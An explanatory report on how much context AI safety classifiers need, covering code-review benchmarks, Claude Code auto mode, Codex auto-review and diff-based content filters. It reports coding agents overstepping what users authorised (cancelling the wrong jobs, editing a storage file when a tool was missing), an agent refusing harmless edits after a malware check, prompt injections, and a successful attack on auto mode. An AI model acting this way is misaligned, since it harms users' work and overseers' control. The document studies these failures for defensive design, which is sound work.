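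A classifier can also give a more useful answer than "safe" or "vulnerable". With only the invoice diff, it could report that the change is safe if every caller checks the name, or recommend adding a check inside `read_invoice`, which would be sensible in both versions. Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector state the conditions that would make a function vulnerable, so that someone can check them against the real program. They also consider letting a detector decline to answer, but one that declined whenever it lacked the necessary context would have declined on all 151 vulnerable functions.

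### High scores from word counts

Published detectors score well when they see only a function, even though a function alone is so rarely enough. To find out how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model on how often each word appeared in a function. Its input didn't include the order of the words, so it couldn't distinguish a check that came before the line it protected from one that came after.

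| Dataset | Best published detector (F1) | Word counts only (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On the first two datasets, the word-count model came close to the best detectors after half an hour of work on a laptop. It must have been using accidental patterns in the data, such as words that are more common in the functions labelled vulnerable. The published detectors may not use the same shortcuts, and the third dataset seems to offer fewer of them. Even so, a high score from a detector that sees little surrounding code is weak evidence that it sees enough.

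A harder test is to give a detector the same function before and after its repair, so that only the unsafe feature changes, as in the paired photographs described earlier. Risse and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them in which leading detectors were barely better than chance at telling the two versions apart.

### When more code made reviews worse

These findings suggest that a model needs to see more of the surrounding code, but it also has to use that code well. Kumar tested this on 100 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review before accepting. Eight language models reviewed each one, and another model compared their comments with those of the original human reviewers.

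Each model worked with three views. The narrowest contained the diff, some basic details and a short AI-written summary of the change. The middle view added code from around the change and from related files, and the widest also added an outline of relevant tests. A model's score, at most 1, rises when it finds issues that humans raised and falls when it invents or repeats issues.

| Model | Diff and summary | With surrounding code | With test outlines too |
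|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Average of all eight | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.105 |

Adding the surrounding code lowered all eight models' scores and accounted for most of the loss mentioned earlier. Two models, both from Mistral, recovered slightly when the test outlines were added.

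Even the best scores were low. With the narrowest view, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, according to Kumar's summary, or 21% to 31% according to the detailed results.

Adding surrounding code hurt performance on the pull requests where it should have helped. On pull requests whose issues involved unchanged code in the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the model received that code. On those whose issues were visible in the changed lines, its score barely moved, from 0.18 to 0.19. Kumar concludes that the models had trouble focusing on the changed lines. Length alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the widest view was about 2,500 tokens and the narrowest about 2,000.

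That small difference also limits what the test can show about very wide views. No model received a whole project, or even all of a large change. The diff included at most four files and about 1,200 tokens, while the median pull request in the full collection changed six files.

The benchmark measures the quality of reviews, not safety. Only one of the 350 pull requests in the full collection was a security fix. A model got no credit for using the extra code to find a real fault that no human had mentioned, and a review made up mostly of such comments lost points.

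It is also unclear how often the changed lines were enough. Kumar gives two different breakdowns of the collection:

| Where the issue lies | First breakdown | Second breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | 34% | 66% |
| In how they interact with the rest of the file | 40% | 21% |
| In other files | 26% | 12% |

The 66% doesn't conflict with Risse and colleagues' results. Kumar sorted the issues largely by where the human reviewers attached their comments, and a reviewer can comment on a changed line after reading other files. For example, someone who knew the invoice website might write "this name is unchecked" beside the first new line.

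### One file against five

*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of extra code much more. It tested seven models on 601 review tasks from 70 Python projects. Each model received a description of the problem, the proposed change, and one, three or five files from the project. A search program chose the files whose words best matched the description. In a separate condition, the models received the files changed in the pull request instead of the search results.

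Scores are out of 100 and combine AI judgements of a review's quality with how closely it matched the human comments.

| Model | One file | Three files | Five files | Changed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 48.1 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 42.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3 | 47.3 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.2 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
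| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 36.0 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.9 | 40.2 | 42.0 |

Among the three search settings, six of the seven models did best with one file, while GPT-5 did best with three. Gemini's score hardly changed. Only Gemini did better with the changed files than with the single retrieved file, and its gain was tiny. This is possibly because the diff already contained the important parts of the changed files, so including them mostly added unchanged code.

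Guo and colleagues didn't test the models without an extra file, so their results can't show whether one file is better than none. They did make that comparison for a classifier they had trained to recognise useful review comments, which was right 75.0% of the time with the reviewed file and 74.3% without it. The file made almost no difference, but judging a comment about code is a different task from judging the code.

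When given the changed files, all seven models scored lower on security fixes than on the benchmark as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest gap, scoring 39.2 on security fixes and 47.5 overall. An average over all kinds of code review may therefore overstate how well a model would do as a security check.

### When selected code helped

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, June 2026) found that extra code helped a language model review changes written in the programming language Go. The researchers took 1,438 short changes that human reviewers had commented on and asked DeepSeek-V3 to list every issue it could find. A second model then revised the code in response to each listed issue, and the researchers counted a success if any revision exactly matched the human programmer's.

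| Code added to the change | Average lines added | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8% |
| Random blocks from files changed at the same time | 149 | 23.0% |
| The function containing the change | 67 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses of names in the changed lines | 81 | 23.7% |
| Similar code from files changed at the same time | 83 | 24.0% |
| The containing function and similar code | 149 | 25.6% |
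| The function, similar code, definitions and uses | 216 | 24.9% |

The human reviewers' comments led to the right revision in only 36.1% of cases, so the best result is closer to the practical limit than it looks.

Adding random blocks with as many lines as the best selection raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the best selection itself. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing the code well. Adding definitions and uses to the best selection lowered the rate slightly, but the difference was only about 10 cases in 1,438 and could be due to chance.

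In a case similar to the invoice example, a programmer had added a check before calling a function named `addLink`, and the human reviewer wanted the check inside `addLink`. The model could make the same suggestion when the function's definition was included in its context.

In another case, the model missed a fault when given more code. The changed line was in a branch for encrypted traffic but used the label "http" instead of "tls". The model detected the fault when given the containing function and a similar piece of code that used "http" correctly. It no longer reported the fault after the researchers also added definitions and uses.

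The model succeeded in about 314 cases without extra code and 368 with the best selection. Combining the two lists of comments gave about 403 successes, so the model gained about 89 cases with the extra code and lost about 35. Some of those losses may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

The benefit of added context also depended on the prompt. With a shorter prompt that left out the checklist of possible faults, showing only similar code, or only definitions and uses, no longer helped, while showing the containing function still did. A developer who changes a classifier's prompt should therefore retest which context to show.

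### Why the results differ

All three experiments used versions of DeepSeek V3, so a difference between model families can't explain why extra code helped in one and hurt in the others.

| Experiment | DeepSeek with less code | DeepSeek with more code |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 0.181 with the diff and summary | 0.118 with surrounding code and test outlines |
| Guo and colleagues | 48.1 with one file | 36.4 with five files |
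| Sun and colleagues | 21.8% with the change alone | 25.6% with 149 selected lines |

The results differ partly because of how much irrelevant code came with the useful code. The fifth file in Guo and colleagues' search matched the problem less well than the first, and each file could run to hundreds of lines. Sun and colleagues added short excerpts chosen for their connection to the change. But Kumar's excerpts were also short and chosen partly by following the program's structure, so relevance doesn't fully explain the difference.

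The two studies also presented the code differently. When the extra code overlapped the change, Sun and colleagues marked it with the diff's plus and minus signs, so the model could see the new lines in place. Kumar supplied the diff and, separately, code from before the change. For the invoice website, the model would get a diff with three new lines and an older copy of `read_invoice` without them. If it confused the two, it could wrongly report that the function returns nothing. As a next step, Kumar proposes clearly marking which code is changed and which is unchanged.

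The scoring may matter just as much. Sun and colleagues counted a success if any of the model's comments was right, and did not penalize wrong ones. With the best selection, the average number of comments grew from 3.1 to 4.1, which gave the model more chances to be right. Kumar deducted points for invented and repeated comments. If extra code led a model to make more good comments and more bad ones, its score could rise under Sun and colleagues' method and fall under Kumar's. For a safety classifier, this would mean higher recall but more false alarms.

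Testing both presentations under both scoring methods would show which difference matters most. Until someone does, the experiments support adding a small amount of closely related code, with the changed lines marked, rather than whole files. They studied ordinary code review, so this may not apply to security, where the line that determines whether a change is safe may be far from the edit.

Choosing code by its connection to the changed lines can also miss a caller. Sun and colleagues looked up the names in those lines. In the invoice diff, `read_invoice` is named on an unchanged line, so their method would miss its caller `show_invoice` and the check there. A security classifier should also look up calls to the function that contains the change. Three lines of code above each call would show this check, but not one made earlier in the program.

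### Why copying can be judged on so little

Other questions about a code change can be answered with hardly any of the program. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, can check whether a suggestion matches public code. According to GitHub, the check compares the suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all the public projects on its site. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a matching suggestion or links to the original and names its licence, if it finds one. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match.

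`read_invoice` is about 150 characters long, which was far too little to judge its security. It may be enough to find a copy, because whether the same text exists elsewhere doesn't depend on who calls the function. The surrounding characters help rule out trivial matches. Thousands of programs probably contain the line `return file.read()`, but far fewer contain it alongside the same four other lines.

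The check also uses information from outside the user's project, comparing its narrow view of the edit with an enormous collection of code. The same approach works for other harms that a classifier can recognise by matching, such as known malware, but it doesn't help with flaws that depend on how the parts of a particular program work together.

GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it can miss recent code. It also leaves out private projects and code stored outside GitHub. A suggestion that appears as the programmer types can get a reference only if the programmer accepts it unchanged.

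A match also doesn't prove that the copying is wrong, because the licence may allow it or the programmer may have written the original. Judging this requires information about the licence, the programmer and the new project, so it makes sense to show the user the source instead of always blocking the suggestion.

### A malware warning on every file

In the first half of 2026, some users of Anthropic's coding agents ran into refusals that began when the agent read a file. In the Hacker News thread *Regression*, a programmer complained about Claude Managed Agents, which they used to generate code at work. Each time the agent read a file, the system attached an instruction to check the file for malware. The agent would check the file, conclude that it was harmless, and then refuse to edit it. The programmer's company still had to pay for the session.

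The thread links to a report about the same problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The report's title calls the problem a regression, a fault that returns after being fixed. The programmer believed Anthropic had fixed it once before, after an earlier Hacker News discussion.

The file's contents are an unlikely cause of this refusal, because the agent had already decided that the file was harmless. The case therefore probably differs from the similar-looking blocked portraits, in which harmless material outside the edit causes a refusal. The programmer thought the agent had read the attached instruction as a ban on changing or writing any code, whether or not the code was malware. If so, the wording was at fault, and an agent that saw only the lines to be edited could have refused in the same way.

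Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running the same edits with no instruction, with the original instruction, and with one that clearly allows edits to harmless files. If the clearer wording ended the refusals, the unchanged code wasn't the cause. If refusals continued mainly for files that resemble malware, the unchanged code would be the likelier cause. The thread contains only a few users' accounts, so it can't show how common either cause was.

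Some harmless files resemble malware. One commenter wanted Claude Code to write tests containing mild exploits to find security holes. A good test for the invoice website would request `../passwords.txt` and confirm that the website refuses. That request looks like an attack on its own, so the classifier would need to see that it belongs to the project's own tests.

Another commenter suggested running the malware check first and, if it found nothing, returning the agent to the point before the check. The agent would continue without the warning or its own thoughts about malware, so neither could affect the edit. This would still use extra computation on every file, but it would separate the safety decision from the programming task, as Claude Code's permission classifier does for actions.

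## What a classifier sees before an AI agent's action runs

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to free up disk space, and the agent requests the command `rm -r build`. Claude Code can ask the user for permission, but people tire of such prompts and approve 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model, instead of the user, decides whether to allow the command.

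Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch two kinds of agent error. An overeager agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared folder after misidentifying it as temporary. The classifier should also stop an agent that is following a prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads.

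### Which actions the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier.

| Action | Does the classifier check it? |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | No |
| Actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | No |
| Editing files inside the project | No |
| Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project, tasks handed to other agents | Yes |

Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest permission rules in auto mode. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, would let the agent do almost anything without a check. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules about that broad and another 5% allowed every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still requires a person's approval for some actions in auto mode, including `rm` commands aimed at critical locations.

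Edits inside the project skip the classifier because checking each one would slow down ordinary programming. Anthropic also points out that users can review these edits with version control.

### What the view leaves out

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the tool results and everything else the agent wrote. In the disk-space example, the classifier would see the user's request, a command that lists the size of each folder, and `rm -r build`. It would not see the list of sizes or a remark from the agent that `build` holds only files the compiler can recreate.

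Anthropic removes the agent's remarks because they could mislead the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had already approved the deletion, or that the folder was definitely its own. A user who writes "this is me" beside a colleague's photograph creates the same problem, because the user, like the agent, is supplying part of the evidence used to judge them.

Tool results can carry prompt injections, so removing the results from the classifier's input keeps that hostile text out. Anthropic adds that the classifier rarely needs tool results. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier can block that action without reading the file. The agent does read tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

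The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for protection against injections.

When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and the classifier is instructed to judge what the script does. But if the script was already in the project, its text would appear only in a tool result, so the classifier would see little more than the script's name.

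An agent can also hand part of a task to a second agent. The first agent then takes the place of the user, so anything it asks for would look authorised, even if the person never wanted it. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier at the handover, while the person's own messages are still in view. It runs the classifier again when the second agent finishes, on everything that agent did.

### A comparison of views without figures

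Anthropic also tested the classifier with more context and with less. Adding the agent's text and the tool results lowered performance on overeager actions, which Anthropic attributes to the longer transcript being harder to read and giving the agent more room to influence the verdict. Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because without the request it couldn't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the agent chose on its own.

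The comparison supports keeping the user's messages, but Anthropic published no figures showing how large the differences were. The comparison also added the agent's text and the tool results together, so the agent's excuses might have caused the whole drop. In that case, tool results alone could have been harmless or even useful. Testing each addition separately would settle this.

### Error rates after each stage

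The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

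The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage flagged. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocks about one harmless call in 250. Such a block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

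In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but allowed the action on weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier's input already included the user's request, so more context might not have helped.

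A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses. The usual formula for the standard error gives

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 52) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 7% to 27%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The true rate could therefore be about half the published figure or nearly twice it. Narrowing the range to 3 points either way would take about 600 cases.

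The interval is also valid only if the sample is representative. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The interval for the data-leak figure is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but that figure comes from invented attempts.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

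Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate in April 2026. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, delete old branches (separate lines of work in a project), restart services or remove stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 (81%) of those 142 through.

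Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the requests vague, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent happened to overstep. In one task, the user owned `job-dev-4812-a`, and the agent had to leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. Targets were permitted or forbidden under a fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and whether the system was for development or live use. The test therefore measures how auto mode handles hard cases, not how often it fails in daily use.

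Many of the misses were also edits that no classifier had examined.

| Type of action | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project, never classified | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The unclassified edits account for 44% of the misses, and nearly all of them came from the tasks about removing stored files. When the agent couldn't find the command-line tool for removing them, it edited `objects.json`, the file that listed the stored items. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to avoid the classifier. The test kept this kind of record inside the project folder, which many real projects don't, so the share of unclassified misses could be much lower elsewhere. But where a project file controls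 a live system, being able to review the edit later may not help much.

Even among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%, and blocked nearly a third of the authorised ones. In the job-cancellation tasks, auto mode missed 17 of 32 unauthorised actions. This result is the most awkward for Anthropic, because its own list of things auto mode should block includes an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the closest match.

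Ji and colleagues used a language model to label the actions. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though some other uses, such as the non-interactive `claude -p` command, still started in manual mode.

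Anthropic justified the switch by comparing auto mode with the people it replaces. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 that auto mode missed, the testers caught six. The testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

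The gap is too large to be chance, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had less reason to be careful than an owner would. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the actions in Ji and colleagues' test were mostly wrong because of who owned the target. A person who knows which jobs are theirs might be better than the classifier at judging those actions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

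In the study most relevant to how much context a classifier should see, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. The classifier now receives the project's git status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. By default, it treats only the working folder and the project's configured remote copies as trusted.

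On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added rules about handling data at the same time, so the extra context may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic also gave no false positive rate for the new version. Still, the added facts are short and bear directly on the action, unlike a full set of tool results.

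A fourth study, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, on average, with no permission checks, so the result is very little evidence of how well the classifier works. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows the security of coding agents, wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, describes a researcher's successful attack and argues that a classifier judging one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of reasonable steps. Anthropic told the researcher that auto mode is a best-effort convenience and not a security guarantee.

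### Codex reviews actions that leave the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, which restricts the files a command can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. If the sandbox lets Codex write to the project folder, `rm -r build` would ordinarily run without review, whereas Claude Code's auto mode would classify it.

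The reviewer also has a wider view than Claude Code's classifier.

| Material | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's visible remarks | No | Yes |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones, sometimes shortened |
| Extra facts | Git status, destination of shared code | Occasional read-only checks |

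A Codex reviewer could therefore find the query that returned job `abc123`, but it could also read an excuse from the agent or a hostile instruction in the same query result.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give figures from OpenAI's own use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three main categories.

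The 90.3% isn't directly comparable to the 83% of overeager actions that Claude Code's classifier caught, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Neither figure covers actions that skip review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never see its actions.

### Why tool results helped only after the user set limits

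In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested both products and a third agent, Qwen Code, for their paper *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They reused Ji and colleagues' 128 requests and counted only actions that reached a checker. In this test, Codex's reviewer also judged commands inside the sandbox if they would change something.

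| Product | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the products. The verdicts also varied between runs. When Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions two more times, it missed 10 and then 16. None of the three products blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

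The researchers then looked for the facts that made each action unauthorised. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule that made the action unauthorised appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. For example, the user had asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. In these cases, even an ideal classifier would have had to guess what the user had authorised.

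To test this, Yang, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to each request that stated which owner, component and environment the agent could touch. They gave nine models the same actions, using one procedure and three views.

| View | Misses with the original request | Misses with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool results added | 62% | 2% |
| Current facts about each target also added | 59% | 1% |

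With the original requests, the extra material didn't change the overall miss rate but reduced false alarms from 25% to 16%. Once the request stated the limits, tool results removed most of the remaining misses. A tool result might show that a job belongs to Sam, but this helps only if the classifier knows that the user meant only Alex's jobs. Kuncheva and colleagues' warning about testing features one at a time applies here, because an experiment with only the original requests would have made tool results look useless for reducing misses.

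When Anthropic removed tool results, it gave up information that helps catch unauthorised job cancellations. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number. Even with the limits stated, models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

Stating the limits also helped the products' own checkers. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% on the repeated actions, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. Codex still missed 20% to 26%, partly because its reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run, it rated 30 unauthorised, medium-risk actions low on authorisation but still approved 16 of them. This fits the design described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions automatically and requires stronger authorisation when the risk is high.

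The clearer requests also changed the agents' behaviour, and none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 new runs. But the added sentences came from the test's answer key, and real users will often forget a limit or state it badly. The experiment also put no hostile text in the checkers' input, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of tool results is worth the exposure to injections that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

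### Showing the classifier what a command did

Some commands depend on files that neither the request nor the command describes. For example, `make clean` deletes whatever the project's build instructions list for deletion. That might be the "build" folder in one project and include the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the agent's command before judging it. The system saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, turns off the network and runs the command. It then gives a language model a short report of the files that changed, the connections the command attempted and any passwords it read. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

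They tested the idea on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
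| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Seeing the conversation made the model more cautious but no better at telling the twins apart. Predicting the effects from the command and the files it used did much the same. Observing the effects solved most of the problem, because the report of them contained the one fact that differed between the twins.

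When the classifier could already see the observed effects, adding the conversation seems to have made things slightly worse, raising harm from about one task to eight. The harm in these tasks was always damage to a protected file, so the user's request added little useful information. The request would matter more in ordinary work, where a user may want the file deleted.

Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, with an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's. The classifier blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with their own system and kept the same models, that share fell to 6.9%. This suggests that what the classifier saw mattered more than which model it used, though Anthropic's own classifier might have scored differently.

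Running a command first works only if the system can undo it. The isolated workspace can restore a deleted folder but can't recall an email or reverse a change to a live server. For such actions, some users of auto mode still rely on people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. It also describes a manager at Garner Health who has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

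## Comparing the result with the original, and checking in stages

Wu and colleagues' classifier did well when it received a short report of what a command had changed. An image or code service can make a similar record of any edit by comparing the result with the original. The simplest method is to run the same classifier on both and act on the difference:

d = s(x′) − s(x)

Here s is the classifier's score, from 0 to 1, and the service blocks an edit when d is above a threshold such as 0.3. With invented scores for sexualised content, this separates two edits whose results score almost the same:

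| Edit | Original | Result | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the colleague's jumper to a bikini | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Block |
| Recolouring the curtains behind a swimwear model | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.01 | Allow |

Subtraction can also cancel a classifier's consistent errors. One of the classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited flagged nearly a fifth of web pictures of women, mainly because of their faces. If an edit doesn't change the face, the face raises both scores by about the same amount, and most of the error disappears from d. If the errors in the two scores each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the error in d has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). That is about 0.45σ with a correlation of 0.9, but 1.41σ with no correlation, which is larger than the error in a single score. An editor that redraws the whole picture may lower the correlation.

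The service should subtract the scores category by category, because a single overall score might stay at 0.8 when a user replaces a stabbing with a nude. Even then, subtraction can't detect a harm that the classifier doesn't score. The councillor's photograph, for example, might score near zero in every category before and after the vodka bottle appears.

A reasoning model that receives both pictures can handle such cases, because a developer can ask it what the edit changed and whether the rules allow that change. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that both read and generate pictures, uses a judge of this kind. Its prompt includes the original, the result and the edit instruction, and instructs the judge to base its verdict on the result and use the original to find what is new. But the prompt also instructs the judge both to flag any forbidden content in the result and to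 check whether the result "introduces" such content. These two instructions lead to opposite verdicts for the war photograph with a speck of dust in the sky, so a developer who borrows the prompt should keep only one of them.

### Where subtraction fails

Suppose a user brightens a picture that the service must never process, such as child sexual abuse material. If the original and the result both score 0.98, the difference is zero and the edit passes. To prevent this, a separate check of the whole upload runs first, and the comparison can't overrule it. This check should cover only the few categories that the service refuses regardless of the edit. Covering all sensitive content would bring back the false alarms that the comparison was meant to remove.

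Scores near the top of the scale can also hide a change. A permitted picture of a model in sheer lingerie might score 0.93, and a forbidden version without the lingerie 0.99, a difference of only 0.06. One fix is to convert each score to log odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which spreads out the ends of the scale. The rise from 0.93 to 0.99 is then 2.0, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 is only 0.24. But a rise from 0.001 to 0.007 is also about 2.0, even though both scores are negligible, so the service also needs a minimum score for the result. If the classifier gives both pictures 0.99, no formula can recover the difference from the scores.

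A user can also make a large change in small steps. If someone shortens the colleague's clothes a little at a time, the score might go from 0.04 to 0.24 and then to 0.44. Each step adds 0.20, which is under the threshold, but together they add 0.40. Comparing each result with the first original would stop the second edit.

The service still needs the comparison with the last version, as these invented cases show:

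| Latest edit | Rise from last version | Rise from first original | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening the colleague's clothes for a second time | 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Putting the colleague in a bikini, after pasting them, fully clothed, over a swimwear model | 0.66 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Uncovering a painted nude that the user had covered to test a layout | 0.75 | 0 | No |

Blocking when either rise exceeds 0.3 catches both harmful edits but also blocks the third. The service can avoid that by allowing edits that exactly restore a version it has already accepted.

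The same choice of baseline arises in code scanning. Semgrep compares a proposed change with the point where the programmer's branch left the main version of the project, so splitting a fault across ten small updates doesn't hide it. But with an old baseline, one person can be blamed for another's work. JetBrains' *Qodana PR mode on Azure Pipelines* describes scans that failed because of files the programmer hadn't touched. The build system had merged in colleagues' recent work, but the scanner was still using the older starting point. Similarly, the last person to edit a shared picture could be blamed for someone else's earlier changes.

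### How Wikipedia separates new text from old

Wikipedia has long compared edits with the pages they change. Volunteers write filter rules for its software, MediaWiki, and the rules can tag an edit, warn the editor or stop the edit. According to the documentation page *Extension:AbuseFilter/Rules format*, a rule can test the added lines, removed lines, old page and new page separately, and can also use facts about the editor, such as account age.

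Wikipedia's filters work with whole lines, and a paragraph is usually one line. If an editor corrects a comma in a paragraph that quotes a swear word, the swear word appears in the added lines. The documentation therefore suggests checking that a word is in the added lines and not in the removed ones. Volunteers have also asked on Phabricator, Wikimedia's tracker for bugs and requests, for variables that hold only the changed words.

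The suggested rule would miss someone who added the same swear word to that paragraph again, because the word is also in the removed line. Counting how often the word appears in the removed and added lines solves this. One filter in the documentation counts the markers for a list of references this way and triggers if the removed lines contain more of them than the added lines.

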